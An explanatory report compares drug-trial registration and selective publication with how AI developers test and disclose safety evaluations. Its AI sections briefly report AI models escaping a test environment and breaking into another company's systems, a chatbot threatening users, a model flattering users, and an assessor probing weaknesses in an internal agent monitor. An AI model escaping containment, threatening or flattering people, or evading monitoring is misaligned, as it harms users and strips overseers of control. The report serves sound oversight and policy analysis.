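The earlier trials also tended to measure things that are easier to change, but this explains little of the drop. Ten of the 17 early successes were on measures such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, while most of the later trials counted events such as heart attacks, strokes and deaths. Among the trials that looked at such events, by a rough count, 7 of the 14 early ones succeeded, compared with 1 of the 21 later ones.

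Better medical care is harder to dismiss as an explanation. Patients who already receive good treatment have fewer heart attacks for a new drug to prevent, and Kaplan and Irvin accept that this could account for some of the trend. The institute also became more closely involved in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin say their study cannot show that registration caused the change. Very large trials often fail to show a significant benefit in any case. Of the 120 analysed in *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, only 33 significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome.

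Publicly funded trials are also weak evidence of what companies do. A public agency often pays for a trial because doctors don't know whether a treatment works, while a company may design one to show that its drug does. Companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials, but the institute was in charge. The success rate has not collapsed in the trials that companies run to win approval.

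### Trials that the 2007 Act covered

In *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* (2018), Zou, Becker and colleagues used Turner's method to test the effect of the 2007 Act. They compared the FDA's verdict with the journal article for each of 142 company-funded trials. The trials tested 37 drugs for neurological and psychiatric conditions, all approved between 2005 and 2014. The Act applied to trials that began after 27 September 2007 or were still running that December.

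| | Before the Act | Covered by the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 101 | 41 |
| On the register | 64% | 100% |
| Results on the register | 10% | 100% |
| Trials the FDA did not judge positive | 29 | 6 |
| – not published | 10 | 0 |
| – published with a misleading conclusion | 7 | 1 |
| – published in agreement with the FDA | 12 | 5 |

Journals published every positive trial in both periods, so the comparison depends on the 29 earlier failures and six later ones. If companies had still left a third of their failures unpublished, all six would have appeared by chance about 8% of the time. Zou and colleagues report a much smaller p-value of 0.002, but they treat the later publication rate as exactly 100%, with no allowance for chance. Three of the drugs also appear in Turner's 2022 study of newer antidepressants, so the two studies are not fully independent.

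Similar studies in other fields found improvements too. *Association of the FDA Amendment Act with trial registration* (Phillips, Desai and colleagues, 2017) covered 183 trials of drugs for heart disease and diabetes. Publication rose from 89% to 97%, and the share of published articles that agreed with the FDA rose from 84% to 97%. For high-risk heart devices, publication rose from 58% to 85%, according to *Registration, publication, and outcome reporting among pivotal clinical trials*.

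The studies agree, so it is fairly safe to say that reporting improved. They don't show that the Act was responsible, because the trials it covered were also the newer ones, and journals had been requiring registration since 2005. Companies also had fewer unfavourable results to withhold, as the FDA judged 91% of the later heart and diabetes trials positive, compared with 76% of the earlier ones. All three studies include only products that the FDA approved, so they cannot show whether companies now publish trials of drugs they have abandoned.

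The 2017 Final Rule extended the duty to report results to trials of unapproved drugs. In *Disclosure and the Pace of Drug Development*, Cunningham, Ederer and colleagues (2025) followed phase 2 trials for two years after completion. Before the rule, companies reported the results of 85% of successful trials and 60% of unsuccessful ones. Afterwards, they reported 92% and 75%. Reporting rose more for unsuccessful trials, as one would expect if companies had been withholding those results. But a gap of 17 percentage points remained, so companies were still either slower to report unfavourable results or less willing to report them at all.

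### When a drug's maker pays for the trial

If registration prevents selective reporting, it should reduce a drug's advantage in trials sponsored by its own manufacturer. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared trials of the same drugs with different funders, to control for companies' choice of which drugs to test and which rivals to test them against. For example, Wyeth, the maker of the antidepressant Effexor, funded 14 trials comparing it with Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of those trials, and in one of the three that had other funders.

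In trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug appeared 49% more effective, relative to the other treatments in the trial, when its maker was involved. Differences in dose, trial length and the patients' age or illness explained almost none of this advantage, although the estimate was imprecise and Oostrom could not observe everything about how the trials were run. Unpublished trials accounted for between half and nine-tenths of it, depending on how many trials are assumed to remain hidden.

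The advantage was smaller after 2005, when journals began to require registration, and smaller among registered trials than among unregistered ones. But registered trials took place about ten years later on average, and the decline was gradual and continued after the 2007 Act. Oostrom therefore finds it difficult to separate the effect of registration from the effects of results reporting and changing attitudes. Decker and Ottaviani found a jump in barely significant results among trials not registered in advance, which also suggests that registration helps, although sponsors who register on time may be more careful in other ways.

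Registration let anyone see that a trial existed, but it didn't make all the results available. Oostrom identified 163 suitable antidepressant trials that sponsors had registered between 2006 and 2010. The study used a collection of published and unpublished data that ran to 2015. That collection had results for only 23% of the trials, and the public couldn't see most of the other results.

### Did companies run fewer trials?

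Economists predicted that compulsory disclosure might make companies test less, and there is now some evidence that it did. In *Information Disclosure and Peer Innovation* (2024), Hsu, Lee and colleagues tracked company drug projects from 2002 to 2012. After the 2007 Act, companies became about 5% more likely to suspend a project and started fewer new ones.

A financial crisis followed the Act almost immediately, so a simple before-and-after comparison would be nearly worthless. Hsu and colleagues compared diseases instead. For diseases where universities ran many of the trials, companies could already learn a good deal from results that academics had registered and published under the journals' rule. The Act could reveal more about diseases where companies ran most of the trials, and suspensions rose more for those diseases. This suggests that disclosure had an effect separate from that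 of the crisis.

The reason seems to be that companies learned from one another's failures. If a rival's drug that works in the same way as yours has just failed, stopping may be sensible, and it spares volunteers a trial that was likely to fail. But companies may also give up on drugs that would have worked. Hsu and colleagues found fewer serious adverse events per drug among the companies most exposed to the Act, and slower growth in the number of active projects. *Consequences of Disclosing Clinical Trial Results*, by contrast, reports that complaints about side effects and product recalls increased for affected companies. More complaints need not mean more dangerous drugs, because doctors who know what to look for will report more. It is therefore still unclear whether patients gained or lost overall.

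The 2017 rule may also have slowed research. Cunningham and colleagues found that the median phase 2 trial took about 700 days before the rule and about 900 after it. The share of phase 1 trials that led to another trial within a year fell from nearly 70% to below 50%. After the rule, but not before it, companies were less likely to start a phase 2 trial when several similar ones had finished but their results were not yet out, apparently because they were waiting to read their rivals' results. The longer trial times are weaker evidence, because costs and methods were also changing, and some of the later trials were probably still running when the pandemic disrupted research in 2020.

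In both studies, companies were reacting to rivals, whereas in most of the economists' models they react to customers. Testing also fell far less in the studies than in the simplest of those models.

### Sixty-seven trials in five leading journals

A register also lets readers check whether an article reports the outcomes its authors had planned. In the COMPare project, a team based at Oxford did this for every trial that five leading medical journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015 (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019). They compared each article with a protocol dated before the trial began, or with the register entry if they couldn't find one. They accepted any change of outcome that the authors disclosed, since there are often good reasons for one. If a change was undisclosed, they sent the journal a short letter of correction.

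| Journal | Trials | Planned primary outcomes reported correctly | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 44% | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 82% | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 71% | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 96% | 20 | 0 |
| All | 67 | 76% | 58 | 23 |

Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had at least one undisclosed discrepancy. This figure is less alarming than it sounds because many of the discrepancies involved secondary outcomes. A typical trial had about 12 of those, and the team sent a letter if even one was missing. The team also did not judge whether a change made the treatment look better, and the sample was not limited to company trials. More worryingly, 13 trials (19%) left out at least one planned primary outcome entirely. The trial reports also included 365 new outcomes, more than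 five per trial, that were not identified as new.

Goldacre and colleagues cite a review of 27 earlier comparisons that found similar problems. A median of 31% of trials had a discrepancy in the primary outcome. In half of the trials where researchers could check the effect on the results, the discrepancy favoured significant findings.

The editors' replies show why registration hasn't ended outcome switching. *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine* said they lacked the space to print every planned outcome, although their articles included several unplanned ones. The *New England Journal* added that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, but this took the COMPare team between one and seven hours per trial, which is too long for a practising doctor. *The Lancet* printed most of the team's letters, after an average of 150 days, and generally left the trial's authors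 to answer them.

The editors of *Annals* made the most serious objection. They wrote that planning outcomes in advance is important but "not an altar at which to worship", because a plan can turn out to be poor, and that register entries are often vague or out of date. They had a point about the entries, since the COMPare team found three different sets of planned outcomes for one *Annals* trial, all from the same period, in two registers and a protocol. But COMPare had asked authors only to disclose their changes, and readers need that disclosure even more when the original plan was unclear.

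The team had to correct two of the 756 discrepancies it recorded. Editors at the *New England Journal* also made a mistake in a dispute over a hepatitis C trial, confusing the fourth week of treatment with the fourth week after treatment ended.

One of that trial's two registered primary outcomes was the number of patients who stopped treatment because of side effects. The article reported this number, 1 of 624, as a secondary result. The change made no difference here because the number was so low, but with a more dangerous drug it could move the main safety finding well down the page.

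Much less is known about whether compulsory registration improved the reporting of harms. Zou and colleagues judged each trial by its primary efficacy outcome and did not examine safety results.

### Why fluoxetine's effect shrank in children

Results can also become less favourable over time for reasons largely unrelated to registration. Fluoxetine (Prozac) was the first of the newer antidepressants to succeed in depressed children. In a trial published in 1997, 56% of patients improved on the drug, compared with 33% on placebo, according to NEJM Clinician. A larger trial also succeeded, and the FDA approved fluoxetine for depressed children in January 2003.

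Later results for fluoxetine were weaker. A 2021 Cochrane review found an advantage over placebo of about 3 points on a scale that runs from 17 to 113. The reviewers had decided beforehand that a difference under 5 points would not matter to patients. In *The loss of efficacy of fluoxetine in pediatric depression*, Plöderl, Lyus and colleagues (2025) divided the trials by fluoxetine's role. The advantage was 5.7 points when fluoxetine was the new drug being tested and 1.9 points when it was the established comparison for another sponsor's new drug.

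Researchers disagree about the reason:

- The early trials may have flattered the drug. Plöderl and colleagues point to a later reanalysis of two of them, which found that the choice of outcomes, time points and methods for handling dropouts affected the results. A large trial funded by the US government also favoured fluoxetine in 2004, however, so company bias is unlikely to be the whole story.
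- Patients' expectations may have changed. In the early trials they had an even chance of getting a placebo. In one later trial, with two doses of a new drug as well as fluoxetine, the chance was only one in four. Patients who expect a real drug may feel better whatever they take.
- Placebo groups did much better in the later trials. Between 33% and 37% of patients on placebo responded in the early fluoxetine trials, against 60% to 63% in three trials from 2014 and 2018, according to *Short- and Long-Term Antidepressant Clinical Trials for Major Depressive Disorder in Youth*.
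- The later trials may have been worse at detecting a benefit. *Antidepressants in paediatric depression*, which defends fluoxetine, notes that trials spread over many hospitals tend to have higher placebo responses and smaller effects. *Antidepressant Efficacy for Depression in Children and Adolescents* argues that many company trials were too poorly run to show whether a drug worked.

The pooled analysis that found so little benefit from paroxetine in young people also produced a widely quoted estimate for fluoxetine, −0.51, which stood out from the rest but was wrong for an unrelated reason. *A Re‐Appraisal of Three Network Meta‐Analyses to Explain the Discrepancy in Findings* (Lyus, Naudet and colleagues, 2026) traced it to an Iranian trial of 40 patients, which had reported that fluoxetine beat an older drug, nortriptyline, by more than four standard deviations, far more than any other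 effect in psychiatry. Other trials had found nortriptyline about as good as placebo, so the pooled analysis made fluoxetine appear far better than placebo too. Without the Iranian trial, the estimate shrinks to roughly the −0.20 implied by the Cochrane review.

The evidence does not establish that compulsory registration exposed an inflated result for fluoxetine. The early trials took place before registration became compulsory, and those with weaker results mostly came after. But the trend over time was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), and expectations, placebo responses and the drug's role in the trial all changed too. The critics also have interests to declare; one of Plöderl's co-authors helped found a clinic for people who want to stop taking antidepressants.

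### Vioxx and Study 329 under today's rules

Nobody can test whether today's American rules would have prevented the two scandals. The inference below applies those rules to the dates of the old trials and assumes that the companies would have obeyed them.

| Trial | Latest date for results today, without an extension | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| VIGOR (Vioxx) | May 2001 | Article in November 2000; FDA posted three more heart attacks in February 2001 |
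| Protocol 091 (Vioxx) | Spring 2002 | Article in 2004 |
| Protocol 126 (Vioxx) | Spring 2002 | Merck never published the details |
| Protocol 078 (Vioxx) | About 2004 | Article in 2005 |
| Study 329 (Paxil) | May 1998 | Article in July 2001 called the drug effective |
| Study 701 (Paxil) | 2002 | Article in 2006 |

Compulsory registration would have helped least with VIGOR. The trial had finished by May 2000, when the article was submitted, so its results would have been due by May 2001 at the latest. By then the FDA had already published the missing heart attacks on its website. Merck might even have been allowed to delay the results by up to two years, because the patients had rheumatoid arthritis and the FDA had not yet approved Vioxx for that. The results would have been better presented, though, because a register entry has a column for each drug. Readers would have seen 20 heart attacks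 on Vioxx beside 4 on naproxen instead of an inverted ratio. The figure for Vioxx might still have been 17 if Merck had applied its cut-off date there too.

The Alzheimer's trials make a stronger case for the rules. Under them, the deaths in protocol 091 would have been public by about March 2002. Merck asked the participants in protocol 078 to sign new consent forms that year, and they or their doctors could have looked up the earlier trial and seen between six and ten more deaths on Vioxx than on placebo, depending on how Merck counted them. The deaths in protocol 078 itself would have stayed private while the trial was running, because sponsors do not have to post interim results.

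Outsiders could also have added up the placebo-controlled trials, as Joseph Ross's team did years later. In that analysis, the extra risk was significant as of April 2002. Most of the results behind that finding would have been on the register by April 2003, almost a year and a half before Merck withdrew the drug. Somebody would still have had to think to look, and would have had only totals to work with.

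The rules would have made more difference to Study 329. Its last patients joined in March 1997 and finished the eight weeks of treatment in about May, so the results would have been due in May 1998. The company could have delayed them by up to two years, to May 2000, by seeking approval for adolescents. Doctors could still have read that the drug had failed on both primary outcomes 14 months before the article said it worked. The company would also have had to post the statistical analysis plan, which Le Noury's team never obtained, and the plan could have settled the argument over the four added measures.

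The American law might not have covered Study 377, which took place mostly outside North America. Today's European rules would probably apply to any of its sites in the European Union.

The journal could still have printed the misleading article, leaving doctors who read only the abstract with the same impression as before. To prevent this, the journal's editor would have had to compare the manuscript with the register, and COMPare found that even the leading journals published articles that omitted a planned primary outcome.

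The suicidal events would probably have stayed hidden too. The register would have shown the excess of serious adverse events on paroxetine, which might have made readers suspicious. But the sponsor chooses the terms used to describe those events, and "emotional lability" would have looked no more alarming in the register than it did in the article. A company would now probably use MedDRA, which has clearer terms, but someone still has to pick the right one. Nobody outside the company can check that choice without the case report forms, which no American rule requires the company to publish.

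Compulsory registration would also have left the companies' internal discussions private. Merck would not have had to post its April 2001 memo on the deaths, and SmithKline Beecham would not have had to post its 1998 plan for Study 329. Lawyers would still have needed a court case to obtain these documents.

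## What AI developers disclose of their safety evaluations

AI developers test their own models for danger and decide most of what the public learns about the results. A few laws now require them to publish some information, and in 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their offices. But nobody keeps a public list of the safety tests that a company has planned or run, so researchers cannot compare a full list of tests with the published ones, as Turner's team did with antidepressant studies.

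### How a developer tests a model

A safety evaluation tests whether a model has dangerous abilities or tendencies, or whether its safeguards hold. A developer usually starts from a threat, such as a novice using the model to make a biological weapon. It then sets a threshold, a level of ability at which it promises stronger protection. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison of 12 companies' policies, quotes OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology. A model reaches this threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could give.

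Staff then test the model. They may ask it questions about laboratory work, set it hacking tasks, or run an uplift trial, which measures how much better novices do with the model's help. They also have to draw out everything the model can do, which developers call elicitation. A model that refuses dangerous requests, or lacks the right software tools, may score low even though a determined user could get it to do much more. Weak elicitation can make a model look safe, just as a small trial can make a drug look harmless. Seven of the 12 policies covered elicitation.

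If the model stays below the threshold, the developer can release it with ordinary safeguards. If it reaches the threshold, the developer is supposed to add protection first, such as filters that block dangerous requests. Nine of the 12 companies had committed to holding back a release when the safeguards weren't ready. The developer describes the tests in a model report, also called a system card or model card, which it usually publishes on the day of release.

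Many thresholds are too vague for an outsider to apply. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the best, Anthropic's, was 34%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and many used words such as "severe" without a way to measure them. Such a threshold resembles a trial whose primary outcome is just "depression", because the company can decide what the threshold means after seeing the results. The scores cover only what companies wrote down, and a careful company may have a vague policy.

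### Sponsor, regulator and journal

Like a drug sponsor, an AI developer designs and pays for its own safety tests, usually runs them, and keeps the data. But no US statute requires the developer to give a regulator its test plans and raw data, as a drug company must.

Several bodies share the regulator's role. The European Union's AI Office receives model reports, California's emergency services office receives summaries of some risks, and government institutes in Britain and the United States test some models by agreement. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes a June 2026 American executive order that called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. By early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework,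 according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026). Officials may therefore know of a danger that users don't, as the FDA did when it held unpublished trial results.

AI developers publish model reports on their own websites, so no journal editor can reject the reports. Journals handled VIGOR and Study 329 poorly, but drug companies began to register their trials because editors threatened to reject papers on unregistered ones. That threat would not work on an AI company, which can reach its customers without an editor's approval. Outside evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, do some of a peer reviewer's work, mostly at the developer's invitation.

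### What the published results leave out

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) measured how well people document AI tests of all kinds. The researchers collected 101,955 published results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Their software matched different names for the same model or benchmark, then checked whether each result came with the information needed to interpret or repeat it.

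Researchers counted 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method, and 96.5% of them lacked at least one basic setting. Reports usually omitted the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum length of an answer. For tests in which the model works through a task in many steps, none of the reports gave the plan or the limits on the model's work. On 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, the outsiders supplied an average of 16.6% of the basic settings and the developers supplied none.

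Hardly anyone checks these scores. For 98.2% of the pairs, only one party had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the team's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 comparisons. Different settings may explain many of those gaps, and the threshold doesn't account for chance.

In the audit, the field for a link to a pre-registered plan was empty for all 635 benchmarks. This does not prove that nobody fixes an AI test's plan in advance. The team filled in its records largely from existing databases and left it to separate registration systems to record commitments made before a test. If none of the databases holds such links, the field would be empty however many plans existed.

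Developers were the only source for 0.8% of results on safety benchmarks, compared with 15.1% for tests of multi-step tasks. However, a collection of public benchmarks is unlikely to include many of the companies' private tests for weapons or hacking risks.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by a team led from Stanford University, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their models. The average score fell from 58 in the 2024 edition to 40 in the 2025 edition, in which IBM scored 95 and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The team had changed the questions and added companies, so the fall probably exaggerates the decline in disclosure. The index also covers topics such as training data and computing power, and a company could do badly on those while reporting its safety tests in full.

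Both projects found a serious lack of detail, which is different from selective reporting. A reader can't repeat a test without knowing the model's temperature setting, but omitting it isn't evidence that the developer chose the score because it was favourable.

### Late and missing model reports

Some companies have released a model without any report. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, calling the release experimental, and published a short model card about three weeks later. In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no system card and said the model was not at the frontier, the group of most capable models. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card in August.

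Companies may also say little after something goes wrong. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) write in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that Microsoft never published a report on the 2023 incident in which its Bing Chat threatened some users. They argue that a report would have helped other researchers but not Microsoft's public image.

It is well established that reports are delayed, but not why. A company may fail to publish a report because the tests went badly, because nobody had finished writing it, or because staff thought the model unremarkable. Auditors of clinical trial registers also have difficulty telling why results are missing. Whatever the reason, a late model report can do harm, since millions of people may be using the model by the time the report is published.

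### Meta's 27 private variants

The closest parallel in AI to selective publication involves tests of models' capability rather than their safety. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors ask two unnamed models a question and vote for the better answer. The votes produce a public ranking, which companies use in their advertising. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) showed that the site let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

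Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even when nobody falsifies anything. Suppose 27 versions of a model are equally good and each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average. A drug company that runs 20 trials in secret and publishes only the best one inflates its result in the same way.

Testing many versions can be innocent, since a developer wants to release the one people like best. The site's operators defended private testing on similar grounds. Some of the 27 versions were probably better than others, and new votes after a release gradually remove the part of a score that came from luck. But readers of the ranking did not know how many versions had been tested. The Meta version that first ranked near the top was also an experimental one, tuned for conversation, and differed from the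 version people could download.

Singh and colleagues could detect the private versions because the tests took place on a third party's website, where the researchers could collect samples of the contests. Outsiders can't sample a developer's own safety tests in this way. If a company ran a test of hacking ability ten times and reported only the run in which the model looked weakest, readers of its model report couldn't tell. No public study has shown that a company has done this.

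### What the law requires

California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI already apply. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must publish | Its safety framework, and a report by the time it releases a new frontier model | Much as in California | Summaries, if needed to assess or reduce the risk |
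| What goes to officials | Serious incidents, and quarterly summaries of risk from internal use | Serious incidents, within 72 hours | The full framework and model reports, and serious incidents |
| What the company decides | Which tests to run and where to set thresholds | Much as in California | Which tests to use for each risk, and where to set thresholds |

California places the fullest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Their reports must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe any role outside evaluators played. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about such risks, but it does not specify which tests a company must run or what results are acceptable. The maximum fine is $1 million for each violation, and Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what would count as violating a framework. It is hard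 to see how a company could violate a framework that says it "may consider" pausing.

In California, a company may remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must describe the kind of information it removed and why. The summaries companies send to the state are harder to obtain than the FDA's reviews were, because California exempts the summaries from its public records law.

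The European code is stricter about testing. Companies that sign it must assess four named risks, including weapons and loss of control, and must normally bring in qualified outside evaluators. They send most of what they write to the AI Office and need not publish it. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the underlying AI Act, but they can choose another way to do so.

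The disclosure rules are weakest for models that a company uses only internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) found that neither the Californian nor the European rules specify what a company must disclose about these models. They may write software, run experiments or help train the next model for months before any customer sees them. California requires a public report only when a model is released, so a danger that arises earlier might appear only in a confidential summary.

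None of the three laws requires a company to publicly register its planned tests before running them, the way trial sponsors must register their outcomes. Illinois's SB 315 instead requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they have complied with the law, including its duty to publish a framework.

### Assessors inside the companies

Outside evaluators have usually tested models through a remote connection, much as a customer would use them. An embedded assessor works inside the company, with roughly an employee's access to systems, staff and documents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two attempts. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. The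 second attempt followed an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. METR and another organisation, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI that summer but could not question the model involved.

Developers later made longer arrangements with outside evaluators. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

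These terms are better than those many doctors accepted from drug companies around 2000, and better than METR's own earlier terms. Under those earlier terms, Anthropic could have vetoed the whole of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed the company's account of whether its models might act against its wishes. Anthropic made no redactions, but the reviewers relied solely on the company's internal report, so they could judge its reasoning far better than its facts.

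METR's next review was much more thorough. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors may have less time to find problems in each one. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and the use of AI. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though Anthropic let METR use its models for free. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict checked the member's work.

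METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the start that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, including estimates of technical progress, forecasts, and details of what might slow the research down. Most of the evaluators concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. Readers cannot properly check this judgement without the redacted evidence.

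Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but said that the details were commercially sensitive. This reason is plausible, since drug companies also learned from one another's trial results once they had to publish them. The redactions may also make AI development safer if faster progress elsewhere would be dangerous. However, outsiders can't tell whether each redaction fits the stated reason.

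METR could publish its main conclusion, which counts in Anthropic's favour because the conclusion was inconvenient for a company that says it worries about AI speeding up its own development. A company trying to hide bad news would more likely have removed the conclusion than the supporting data. METR could also say where its findings depended on redacted evidence, so readers at least know what kind of information they are missing. The VIGOR article gave readers no such warning about the three heart attacks.

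Partway through, Anthropic also withdrew a planned check in which METR was to examine how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had not reached a conclusion by then. In a drug trial this would be a dropped outcome. The change would have passed COMPare's test because METR disclosed it, but the public still doesn't know how Anthropic divided its computing power.

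An invited assessor also depends on the company's goodwill. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. FDA inspectors, by contrast, do not need a drug company's invitation to return.

### Two versions of Anthropic's August report

METR found its clearest discrepancy in an earlier document, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The report covers dangers such as models acting against the company's wishes and automating AI research. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by a factor of less than 2. In the private version, which METR also read, the company's central estimate was just below 2, according to Brinsa, and the company thought this more likely too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

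In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models carried a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR also judged that the report had understated the acceleration. It calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and said that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

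The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, given how uncertain both numbers are, and the public sentence was consistent with the company's best estimate. But Anthropic left out its doubt about which side of the threshold it was on, when crossing it had consequences under its safety policy. The Paxil article similarly used the word "effective" in its abstract, while its authors spoke of a "signal" under oath. There is good evidence that Anthropic's public statement was more reassuring than its private one, but this falls well short of proof that it hid a test result, and its motive is unknown.

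The dispute over the threshold was short. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought, on reading the evaluators' assessment, that Anthropic had already crossed it. On 10 November Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

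METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic report for a different fault, weak evidence. In a May review, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how staff used its models, and METR thought the sample too small and the questions too crude to reveal much about risk. Readers could judge the evidence for themselves where Anthropic had published it.

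Anthropic has also published unfavourable information about itself. In the August report, it disclosed an eleven-month gap in its safeguard classifiers that it had not noticed earlier, and it revised a previous risk rating as a result. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) calls this a "quiet retroactive downgrade". However, the report was public, and outsiders would probably not have found the gap otherwise.

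### Is there an AI case comparable to Vioxx?

The Merck documents established that the company had an analysis showing a threefold death rate among patients on Vioxx, gave the regulator a milder one and kept its trial running. So far, nobody has produced similar public evidence that an AI developer found a serious danger in a safety test, concealed it and left people to come to harm.

The closest parallel may be OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. Some of the company's expert testers had said beforehand that the model's behaviour seemed slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because other tests looked good and users in a trial seemed to like it. Putting those results ahead of the testers' opinion was poor judgement, but OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published an account of the testers' warning within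 about a week.

The lack of a documented case is weak evidence that none exists. Outsiders learned what Merck knew only because patients sued. Harm from an AI model may also be harder to trace than a heart attack, since the victim of a cyberattack may never learn that a model helped the attacker. Lawsuits over chatbots have begun, however. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI and later alleged that it had cut short the safety testing of GPT-4o. Such a case can make internal test results public, unless the parties settle first.

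## Whether compulsory pre-registration would work for AI safety evaluations

An AI developer can run a safety test and see the result before deciding what counts as dangerous. Drug companies had much the same freedom with their trials until journals, and later governments, required them to register trials in advance. Researchers have begun to propose pre-registration for AI tests, nearly always as a voluntary practice. A compulsory version would face problems that trial registers never had, because a developer can test a model for a few cents without a hospital, patients or witnesses.

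### Who has proposed what

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a six-phase protocol for evaluators, from choosing goals to writing up results. Before collecting any data, the evaluator files the plan in a repository that records the date. After the analysis, the evaluator files a final report beside the plan and explains every departure from it. The evaluator may make the plan public or show it only to a review board or another trusted body. Carro and colleagues compare AI developers with drug companies that hid evidence of side effects, and they hope that companies, publishers and regulators will adopt the protocol. They do not ask for a law, and they do not say who would run the register.

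In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a checklist for model reports that describe chemical and biological tests. They want developers to state which results would have ruled a dangerous ability in or out, which conditions would have falsified their overall conclusion, and whether they had pre-registered those conditions. As worded, a developer could satisfy the pre-registration item by admitting that it had not pre-registered them. McCaslin and colleagues cite Merck's handling of Vioxx as a warning of what can happen without such standards.

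Government guidance is milder than compulsory pre-registration. In January 2026 the US standards agency, NIST, released a draft guide to automated benchmark tests, known as AI 800-2, and invited comments until 31 March. The announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, presents the guide as voluntary and does not mention pre-registration. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes, built on the draft in *Best Practice* (2026). The network wants outside evaluators to specify what they are testing for before they start, and to record any changes they make to the test along the way, with the reasons and the effect on the results. An evaluator could do all of this without publishing anything.

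In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) recommend pre-registration for the independent auditors they hope will one day inspect AI companies. An auditor would specify the questions, measures and success criteria before seeing any results. Britain's AI Security Institute already uses pre-registration in its own testing, according to Carro and colleagues.

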